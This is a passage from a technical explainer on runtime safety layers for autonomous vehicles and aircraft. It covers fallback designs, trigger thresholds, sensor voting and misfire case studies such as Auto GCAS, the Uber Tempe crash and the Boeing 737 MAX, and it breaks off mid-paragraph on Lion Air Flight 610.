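command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. Blending can change a command that was already safe. In the wall example, when the car is 1 meter from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, braking at 0.5 m/s² meets the condition. A minimal filter would leave that command unchanged, but a blend with λ = 0.37 would brake at about 0.7 m/s².

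The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and turned to fly along the edge of forbidden airspace while the pilot tried to bank into it. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the commanded g-force, which the aircraft did not follow exactly. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup maneuver. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the filter more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot some control. The filter also started intervening rather far from the altitude floor.

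The tests are good evidence that such a filter can work on a fast, full-size machine whose operator is trying to defeat it. The evidence for the mathematical guarantee is weaker, because the proof applies exactly only to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and assumes a zero angle of attack. The tests also used a human pilot, and a learned policy might probe the limits in other ways.

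### Selecting among plans

A correcting filter works on one command at a time, which suits controlling speed and altitude better than deciding whether to overtake a parked truck. For decisions like that, the layer can collect several complete plans and reject the unsafe ones, as the robot with the four-step ladder of fallbacks does.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, apply the idea to driving. They combine PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules, with FlowDrive\*, a learned planner with some hand-written post-processing. Mosaic makes each decision in a fixed order:

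1. Each planner proposes a path with speeds.
2. A checker rejects any plan that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction.
3. A scoring formula ranks the remaining plans. Collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise it depends on time to collision, progress and comfort, in descending order of weight.
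4. If both plans fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line. This emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check.

Mosaic was evaluated on nuPlan, a simulated driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, and on interPlan, a harder set of 80 unusual scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | nuPlan, other cars replay their recorded paths | nuPlan, other cars react | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
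| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive\* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

The gain is largest on interPlan, where neither planner is reliable alone. In ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road, both planners scored zero and Mosaic scored 29.80.

Selecting the better plan improved the driving but did not prevent more collisions than the checker already had. This is clear from the number of collisions the car caused in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios:

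| Version | Collisions caused |
|---|---|
| Either planner with its original safety check | 25 |
| Both planners with selection but no check | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check and emergency stop | 17 |
| FlowDrive\* with Mosaic's check and emergency stop | 15 |
| Full Mosaic | 16 |

A second planner helped avoid needless stops. Both plans failed the check in only 0.12% of time steps, compared with about 0.4% for each planner alone.

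The planners' original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², the benchmark's limit for comfortable braking. Mosaic checks at every speed and brakes at 8.0 m/s². Le Large and colleagues changed the speed range and the braking rate at once, so their results don't show how much the harder braking contributed.

A simple calculation suggests that the changes depend on each other. A car can stop before reaching a stationary obstacle two seconds away only if its speed in m/s is at most four times its deceleration in m/s². This limit is about 58 km/h with the old braking and 115 km/h with the new. If the old check had been extended to faster driving, it would often have triggered a stop too late. At 130 km/h, even 8.0 m/s² is not enough, because the car covers 72 meters in two seconds and needs about 82 to stop.

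Mosaic does not keep the car in a safe set. It looks two seconds ahead, using one forecast of what other road users will do, and does not check its emergency stop. This makes it easy to add to existing planners, but its safety is supported only by testing, without a proof.

*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes a similar design called GuardLTF. It leaves a learned, camera-only planner unchanged and adds a second learned component that produces an alternative path farther from the road edge. Hand-written rules choose between the two paths, shorten a path that would hit another vehicle, and decide when a stationary car may start moving.

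In 3,625 simulated scenes of five seconds each, GuardLTF cut the number of scenes with a collision or a road departure from 103 to 45. Basic rules without the second path cut it only to 90, so most of the improvement came from having a better plan to choose. Those rules also lowered the average score from 0.936 to 0.924, because a car made less progress when the rules held it at a standstill. But on a separate test set of 1,000 scenes, the same rules raised the score from 0.9205 to 0.9711. The effect of cautious rules on the score can evidently vary a lot with the mix of scenes.

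### Why every guarantee depends on the state estimate

Like the simple braking rule, the shuttle's decision module depends on the perception system's distance estimate. If every estimate is two meters too high, the module in the earlier example still brakes at an estimated 17.2 meters, but the obstacle is only 15.2 meters away, and the shuttle hits it at about 3.7 m/s.

GuardLTF's failures show the same problem in practice. Most of the original planner's failures were road departures of a few tens of centimeters, at places where its own predicted map still showed road. A rule that checked the path against that map therefore fixed only a minority of them. Shu and colleagues fixed more by training the second path against accurate maps, but 38 of the 45 remaining failures were still road departures.

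Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If a distance reading may be off by up to two meters, the module can subtract two meters from every reading. Mehmood and colleagues similarly simulate every position and speed their robots might have, given the sensor error. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the outer part of the visible area as hidden.

Such a margin does not cover an object that the software misses completely. When the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, its software was not tracking her, so widening the estimate of her position would not have helped. A fallback can also do harm if its own inputs fail. In the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system, a bad attitude reading could turn a pull-up into a dive, so engineers programmed the system not to act when a supporting system has failed.

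### Which design suits which system

| Design | What happens to an unsafe command | What engineers must provide | What they can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A backup controller replaces it | A verified backup and its safe set | The system never leaves the safe set |
| Black-Box Simplex | The last checked plan replaces it | A fast, accurate simulator and a safe first plan | A safe plan is always in storage |
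| Control barrier filter | The nearest safe command replaces it | A function *h* and a model of the motion | The system never leaves the set where *h* ≥ 0 |
| Selecting among plans | The layer discards the plan and uses another | Several plans, a checker and a last resort | Only what the checker tests, unless each plan must end in a verified fallback |

Every proof in the table assumes an accurate state estimate and a correct model, including a model of how other road users may move.

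Simplex is the best default when a simple action works almost everywhere and the system rarely needs it, as with braking for a slow shuttle or a warehouse robot. Black-Box Simplex makes more sense when the only good backup is complex software, as with a group of aircraft that can't stop. Black-Box Simplex needs enough computing power to finish most checks on time.

A correcting filter suits machines that operate for long periods near a physical limit, such as a maximum height, speed or force, especially if a sudden switch could hurt someone or damage the machine. It works poorly when the safe options are very different from each other. If the policy steers left around a cyclist and the backup steers right, a blend of the two may steer straight into the cyclist.

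Selecting works well for planners that already produce several plans, and for decisions that depend on the whole scene. It shouldn't be the only protection, because every plan may be bad. The shuttle could select among complete plans twice a second and keep its simple braking rule as a lower-level check that reacts faster and uses separate sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft designs with such nested checks, one for each level of control from the mission plan down to the aircraft's stability.

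They also advise against adding any such layer if a simple controller can do the whole job, because the extra software costs money, needs testing and can fail. For example, a shuttle that only follows a fixed track at walking pace may not need a learned planner, and without one it doesn't need the extra layer.

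## Writing the trigger and setting its threshold

Simplex modules, filters and plan selectors all need a trigger. Engineers have to choose what it measures and how extreme the measurement must be before the fallback takes over. A more sensitive trigger misses fewer real dangers but fires more often when there is no danger.

### What a trigger can measure

| Input | Example for the shuttle | Main weakness |
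|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | Brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance | Treats a bag and a child alike |
| The planner's proposed action | Reject a turn too sharp for the current speed | A command can look harmless because the planner missed the hazard |
| Predicted motion | Brake if a cyclist's forecast path crosses the shuttle's | People change direction, and errors grow with time |
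| The model's uncertainty | Slow down if the detector's confidence drops below 60% | A learned model can be confident and wrong |
| Component health | Pull over if the laser scanner stops sending data | Many dangerous errors happen when nothing is broken |
| Limits of the operational design domain | Pull over if visibility drops below 100 meters | The shuttle needs a reliable way to measure visibility |

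A trigger based on distance and speed is the best starting point because it is easy to check. Adding a forecast lets the shuttle react to a cyclist who is not yet in its way, but forecasts are less reliable further ahead. At 15 m/s, a heading error of two degrees shifts the shuttle's predicted position by about half a meter after one second and two meters after four.

To monitor component health, Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that each part sends a "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is still running, and that its data fall within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor or a reported speed of 400 km/h, but not a detector that misses a pedestrian, because an empty road is also a reasonable reading.

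A trigger that relies on the policy's own perception fails when that perception fails. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 5% of obstacles, and the planner avoids every obstacle the detector reports. A braking rule that uses the same detector then prevents no collisions, because the shuttle hits only obstacles the detector missed. If the rule used a separate sensor that independently missed 5% of obstacles, both would miss only 0.25%. Shared perception is less of a problem when the planner makes a bad decision about a detected obstacle, such as trying to squeeze past a truck.

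The same weakness can affect a rule that looks independent. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that takes spoken-style instructions. Before the robot plans a route, a language model scores the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for references to things that aren't on the robot's map, and for contradictions with the map. Simple fixed rules then decide whether the robot carries out the instruction, asks a question or refuses. But the same language model produces both the scores and the plans, and both depend on the same map. An error in the map could therefore make both the plan and the trigger wrong.

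Their design also shows how averaging can hide a high score. The three scores have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the robot asks a question if the total exceeds 0.30 and refuses if it exceeds 0.70. If someone sends the robot to a piano that doesn't exist, the instruction might score 0.9 for missing objects and zero for the rest, for a total of 0.36. The robot would then ask a question when it should refuse. Sobczak and colleagues therefore check each score against its own ceiling first, and the robot refuses if the missing-object score is above 0.80, whatever the total.

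### The latest moment to act

For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the latest moment to act follows from the stopping distance. During a delay of *t* seconds, while the sensors, computer and brakes respond, the vehicle keeps its speed *v* and travels *vt*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it travels another *v*²/2*a*. The total is

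*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 15 m/s with a delay of half a second, this gives:

| Braking | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 26.25 m | 1.75 s |
| 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 35.6 m | 2.4 s |

With the gentler braking, the trigger must fire more than nine meters earlier, when it is less clear whether the obstacle will still be there by the time the shuttle arrives. Suppose pedestrians take two seconds to cross the shuttle's path, during which the shuttle travels 30 meters. Anyone who steps out more than 30 meters ahead is clear before it arrives, so the shuttle doesn't need to brake for them.

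But the trigger will still fire if the shuttle comes within its stopping distance while the person is in the way. With hard braking, this happens for anyone who steps out between 30 and about 56 meters ahead. With gentle braking, the range extends to about 66 meters. If people are equally likely to step out at any distance, the gentler version brakes needlessly about 36% more often. In this simple model, the number of needless activations is proportional to the stopping distance.

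Each gentle stop is less likely to make a passenger fall, so the gentler version could still cause fewer injuries overall. Driving more slowly avoids much of the dilemma. The shuttle can stop gently from 10 m/s in 17.5 meters, while hard braking from 15 m/s takes 26.25 meters. In a crowded street, a lower speed limit may reduce needless braking more than a better trigger would.

### How Auto GCAS waits

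The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a well-documented example of a trigger that fires as late as it can. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. As the third call went out, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Shapiro's Air Force account in *Point of Recovery*, the jet had been less than four seconds from a fatal crash.

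Warnings alone could not have saved an unconscious pilot, and they had worked poorly even for pilots who were awake. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified needless warnings as the main limitation of earlier ground-avoidance systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them.

Auto GCAS bases its trigger on the predicted path of the fallback maneuver. It calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and takes over when that path would touch a safety buffer added to a stored map of the terrain. A pilot can therefore dive straight at the ground without triggering it, as long as there is still room to pull out. Once it takes over, it keeps control until the jet is clear of the terrain.

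Engineers ranked three requirements for the system:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system must not act during aerial refueling, when the jet is flying too slowly to recover, or when a supporting system has failed.
2. **Do not interfere.** The system must not act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which gives them less protection.
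3. **Prevent collisions.**

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to an open-source version of the system, puts preventing collisions last among its priorities. If it is uncertain whether acting will help, the system does nothing. The guide explains that operators will turn off a system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. Unexpected pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot.

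To find out when pilots consider a recovery unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them fly toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot pulled up on reaching their own comfort limit, then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers measured how much longer the pilot could have waited before even the system's recovery would have touched the ground. Based on the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds and counted any activation with less time left as not a nuisance.

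In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out that earlier work used height above the ground. Time is a better measure because 500 feet is plenty of room in level flight but almost none in a steep dive. They describe an acceptable recovery as "aggressive and timely", meaning it uses much of the aircraft's maneuvering ability and starts neither too early nor too late.

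A late recovery works only if it is forceful. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses 100 meters of height every second. If we ignore the time it takes to roll level, a 5 g pull-up, the force Auto GCAS uses, loses about 135 more meters before the jet levels out. A 2 g pull-up loses about 510 meters, so it has to start almost four seconds earlier. Starting that early is well outside the 1.5-second limit, and an alert pilot would find the recovery needless.

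*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines this idea mathematically. A recovery is free of nuisance if it uses the largest allowed command until the aircraft is closest to the ground, and that closest point lies exactly on the edge of the buffer. A correcting filter that intervenes gradually would fail this test. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore adjust their filter to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed so that it acts late and hard. The adjusted filter prevented a crash in 849 of 850 simulated F-16 dives.

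Small civilian aircraft need another solution, because their certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. But these aircraft fly more slowly and can turn tightly, so they can also escape to the left or right. A system with three escape routes can wait to activate as long as one of them remains open. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report few needless activations in 53 test flights of such a system, about 61 hours in total. They conclude that gentler recoveries may be enough if the system can choose among several routes. This is promising, but 61 hours is too short to measure how often a rare event occurs.

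The evidence for the F-16 system is stronger. According to Shapiro, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the pilots must have been provoking the system, and the recoveries weren't a random sample of real emergencies. If they had been, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The tests are better evidence of whether the system works when needed than of how often it acts needlessly on an ordinary mission.

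The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to an undated official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The head of the Israeli arm of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, more recently put the total at at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports similar plans for two types of Navy jet.

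Counts of rescues don't include needless activations, but pilots' attitudes give some indication of how well the designers controlled needless activations. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. Pilots also liked two arrows on their display that move together as an activation approaches, though Lyons and colleagues caution that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. The sample was small, and test pilots may not think like other pilots.

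The shuttle's engineers can copy only part of this design: they can base the trigger on the fallback's predicted path and measure when attentive drivers would brake. But F-16 pilots are strapped in and trained for 5 g, while the shuttle's passengers may be standing. A pedestrian, unlike mapped terrain, may also move the wrong way in the last second. The shuttle therefore needs a larger margin and will brake needlessly more often.

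### Calculating the threshold from costs

The 1.5-second limit came from pilots' judgments. Engineers can also calculate a threshold by comparing the harm from acting with the harm from not acting. *p* is the probability that harm will occur if the layer does nothing, and *L* is the size of that harm. Acting prevents a share *e* of it. If there was no danger, acting causes harm *c*, such as bruising a passenger.

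Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* for the needless cases plus *p*(1 − *e*)*L* for the harm it fails to prevent. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*.

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*c* < *peL*, so the layer should act when *p* is greater than

*p*\* = *c*/(*c* + *eL*).

Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and braking averts 80% of that harm. Then *p*\* = 1/801, or about 0.00125. The shuttle should brake if there is more than about one chance in 800 that it will otherwise hit someone. Right at the threshold, 800 out of 801 stops are needless, though the share is lower when the danger is clearer. Whether it is fair to impose so many minor harms is a separate question. The threshold changes with each of the assumptions:

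| Case | *c* | *L* | *e* | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.12% |
| Several passengers are standing | 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.62% |
| The shuttle moves slowly, so a collision does less harm | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| The brakes act too late to avert most of the harm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.50% |

Hobbs and colleagues similarly contrast elevators with fighter jets. An elevator door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, and they can take the stairs instead, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing someone. A needless pull-up in a fighter jet interrupts the mission, so *c* is much higher.

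The formula compares acting now with never acting, but the shuttle can often wait for another sensor reading. If it detects a doubtful object 40 meters ahead, it can wait a tenth of a second and still have 38.5 meters left. It can keep waiting until 26.25 meters, the shortest distance in which it can stop. If the trigger fires at 20 meters, the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s, with a third of its original kinetic energy. A sensible trigger therefore waits until the last moment at which the fallback still works fully, and then acts if *p* is above *p*\*.

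It is easy to set *c* too low, because a needless activation can do more harm than the immediate bruise or delay. One pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Suppose one in 100 needless stops leads the shuttle's operator to disable the braking rule, and the rule would otherwise have prevented harm worth 500 over its remaining life. That adds 5 to the average harm from each needless stop, so *c* rises from 1 to 6 and *p*\* from 0.12% to 0.74%.

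Without this correction, a very large *L* pushes the threshold close to zero. LeClair and colleagues consider the argument that a system should act whenever the risk of hitting the ground exceeds one in a million, since such crashes are usually fatal. They reject it because it could be used to justify a poorly performing system. They propose limits for each type of error instead:

| Type of error | Proposed limit per flight hour |
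|---|---|
| Needless but harmless activation, cruising over mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Needless but harmless activation, flying continuously low over mountains | 1 in 10 |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Faulty activation that creates a danger of collision, near airports | 1 in 10,000 |
| Faulty activation that creates a danger of collision, cruising | 1 in 100,000 |

In cruise, the limit for an activation that creates a danger is 100 times stricter than the limit for one that is merely unnecessary. A single value of *c* would hide this difference. The shuttle's engineers should likewise distinguish a stop that only annoys passengers from one that leaves the shuttle on a railroad crossing.

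The formula also needs an accurate estimate of *p*. If a learned model estimates 0.1% when the true probability is 0.5%, the trigger may not fire when it should. Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. At a true probability of 0.125%, engineers need about 8,000 cases to see ten harmful outcomes. A fixed distance or time is therefore often more practical. Engineers can use the formula to check the fixed rule by estimating how many of its activations would be needless and comparing the costs.

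### Voting among sensors

With one sensor, moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Adding sensors can reduce both. Suppose the shuttle has several independent channels, each with a sensor and its own detection software. On any check, each channel has a 1% chance of reporting an obstacle that isn't there and a 5% chance of missing one that is.

If the shuttle brakes when at least two of three channels report an obstacle, a false alarm requires two or three of them to be wrong together. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

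3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

A miss also requires at least two channels to fail:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

The alternatives use two channels, and the shuttle brakes either when one of them reports an obstacle or only when both do:

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 5% |
| One out of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
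| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |

One out of two misses the fewest obstacles but doubles the false alarms. Two out of two almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly a tenth of obstacles. Two out of three misses fewer obstacles and raises fewer false alarms than a single channel, but it requires a third sensor.

The best choice depends on how common real emergencies are. In the earlier figures, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 800, the harm that braking would have prevented. If we ignore the price of the sensors, one out of two is best when more than about one check in 195 involves a real emergency. Two out of three is best between that rate and about one in 365,000, and two out of two is best below that. Emergencies are rare in ordinary driving, so two out of three is usually a good default.

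The voting rule also determines what happens when a channel fails. If one of two channels gets stuck reporting an obstacle, a one-out-of-two rule brakes the shuttle constantly. If one goes silent, a two-out-of-two rule never fires. A two-out-of-three rule keeps working in both cases, but with one silent channel it behaves like a two-out-of-two rule and misses 9.75% of obstacles. The shuttle should therefore treat a silent channel as a reason to slow down or end the trip.

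Even 0.03% is a high false alarm rate for a system that checks often. At ten checks per second, the shuttle makes 36,000 checks an hour. If every check were independent, two-out-of-three voting would produce about 11 false alarms an hour. Engineers could reduce this to about one in 300 hours by requiring the alarm to last for two checks in a row. In practice, the improvement would be smaller, because whatever causes a false alarm on one check is often still there on the next. Waiting for the second check also takes a tenth of a second, which adds 1.5 meters to the stopping distance at 15 m/s.

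A single cause can also make several channels fail at once. Fog can blind several cameras, and three copies of the same detector will misread the same unusual pedestrian. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors come from causes that affect all three. Two-out-of-three voting then misses 1.1% of obstacles instead of 0.7%, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.03% to 0.12%. The miss rate for one-out-of-two voting rises proportionally more, from 0.25% to 0.7%. If all the errors are shared, voting has the same error rates as a single channel.

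Using different types of sensor reduces this problem. A thin plastic bag that fools a camera and a laser scanner may be almost invisible to radar. But the channels may still share a power supply, a clock or a map. An aircraft with Auto GCAS could have three perfect altitude sensors and still fly into a hill missing from the system's terrain database. Multiplying the error rates of single channels is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how often they fail together. Engineers need to test the channels together, in fog, glare and heavy rain, and count how often they are wrong at the same time.

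## How triggers misfire

A carefully calculated threshold controls only the errors its designers included in the calculation. Triggers on real machines have also failed because of an added delay, a broken sensor, a situation nobody planned for, or hundreds of copies firing on the same evening.

| Kind of misfire | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Needless activation | The layer acts when there is no danger | Unwarranted emergency braking in cars and trucks |
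| Suppressed activation | The trigger detects a danger, but another rule holds back the response | Uber test car, 2018 |
| Bad input | The rule works as written on a false measurement | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 |
| Condition not foreseen | No rule covers the situation, or the wrong rule takes priority | Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 |
| Many copies at once | Each car's response is tolerable alone, but not in hundreds of cars together | San Francisco blackout, 2025 |

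Moving the threshold does little for the last three kinds, which need different remedies.

### Needless activation: braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking is a fallback layer over a human driver. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because the system could brake suddenly and too early. Hyundai had received 376 reports of the problem, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). In four of them, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly causing four injuries. Although no part had broken, the camera software was "conservatively tuned" and reacted to vehicles ahead sooner than drivers expected.

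Two other investigations show that the number of complaints predicts harm poorly. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler trucks that braked with nothing in front of them. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year inquiry into "phantom braking" in Teslas. That braking involved cruise control and automated driving features rather than emergency braking.

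| | Hyundai | Daimler trucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 421,078 | about 250,000 | 695,000 |
| Reports | 376 | 347 | 25,900 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 0.9 | 1.4 | 37 |
| Crashes | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Outcome | Recall | Investigation upgraded in October 2025 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |

One of the Daimler reports involved a death. The Teslas had by far the most reports per vehicle, yet NHTSA found no collisions. The main reason is probably that the braking was brief. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator.

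If the driver behind brakes in the same way but later, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by the delay times the speed lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 meters when the vehicle in front slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s), and by 44 meters when it stops from 65 mph (29 m/s). A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of only 29 meters. Daimler reported that the vast majority of its needless activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph, which would shrink the gap by about 3 meters. The crashes may therefore come mostly from a small number of longer activations, or from drivers who were following very closely.

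In vehicle data, a needless activation appears as a brake command without an obstacle that stays in view, and the driver often presses the accelerator afterward. Comparing groups of vehicles helps locate the cause. Daimler sold the same truck models with braking systems from two product lines, and one line had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that the cause was the trigger rather than the roads or the trucks, although the buyers may also have differed. Patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data partly coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

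Complaint counts are a poor measure of the misfire rate. Complaints about the Teslas rose around the time of a related recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. They later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed its software, but fading publicity may explain part of the drop.

Hyundai's remedy is new software that matches drivers' expectations of when the brakes should act and how close the vehicle ahead should be. This usually means braking later, which leaves less room to stop. Suppose the old setting stopped a car from 15 m/s just short of an obstacle, braking at 6 m/s². If the new setting brakes 0.2 seconds later, the car has 3 meters less to stop in and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s, or about 13 mph. A real system may have enough safety margin to absorb the delay, but the delay still reduces that margin.

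The harm from making a trigger less sensitive is also harder to see than the benefit. Drivers complain when the car brakes for nothing, but they have little reason to suspect the trigger after a crash that earlier braking would have prevented. A manufacturer that tunes its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it brake too late. Engineers can avoid this by running the old and new settings on the same recorded emergencies and comparing collisions as well as false alarms.

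### Suppressed activation: the Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers worried about needless braking too, and their remedy contributed to a death. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

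| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The laser scanner's classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classified her as "other", partly in the path, and planned to steer around her |
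| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicted a bicycle fully in the path and declared an emergency, but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating the woman as newly detected and did not predict that she would cross. The car was about 74 meters away 3.9 seconds before impact, and moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it within 50 meters.

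Uber deliberately added the one-second wait before braking, which it called "action suppression," because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. The system didn't alert her when the second began, and she was looking down toward her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors.

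The delay was only one of several protections against violent braking. The system could not brake harder than 7 m/s², and it could not increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. If the car could not avoid a collision within those limits, the system did not brake hard to soften it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, which put the car about 22 meters away when the system declared an emergency, separates their effects:

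| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking at once, within both limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| Braking at 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| Braking at 9 m/s² immediately, about the most the car could do there | The car barely stops in time |

The last two rows are optimistic because real brakes take time to respond. Even so, removing only the one-second delay would have helped little, and the limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more.

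Uber had also disabled a second layer, the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably too favorable, but the NTSB agreed that disabling the layer had increased the risk.

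When a system suppresses braking after its trigger condition is met, passengers feel no jolt, nobody complains, and there is usually no crash. Uber's test cars had driven the route of their fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before it happened. Engineers can find the fault only if the system records every time the trigger condition was true and the brakes stayed off. They can then check how many of those dangers were real and how much time the delay in braking used up.

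After the Tempe crash, Uber began keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allowed maximum braking to soften an unavoidable collision, and made Volvo's system available during automated driving. These changes also cause more hard braking for false alarms, which can lead to rear-end crashes. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving test cars from behind 25 times, though NTSB's count does not show how many of those cars had braked needlessly.

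One compromise is to brake moderately while the system checks. If the Uber car had braked at 4 m/s² during the one-second check and at 7 m/s² afterward, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 29 mph, with a little over half the energy of the actual impact. In a false alarm, the car would slow by about 9 mph instead of making an emergency stop.

### Bad input: the Boeing 737 MAX

Uber's trigger did too little, whereas the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX acted repeatedly on a false reading. MCAS was a fixed rule that intervened in human pilots' flying. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep, it tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor to measure that angle, although the aircraft had one on each side.

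On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down when the measured angle of attack is too high. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control columns, it waited five seconds and then acted again. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short.

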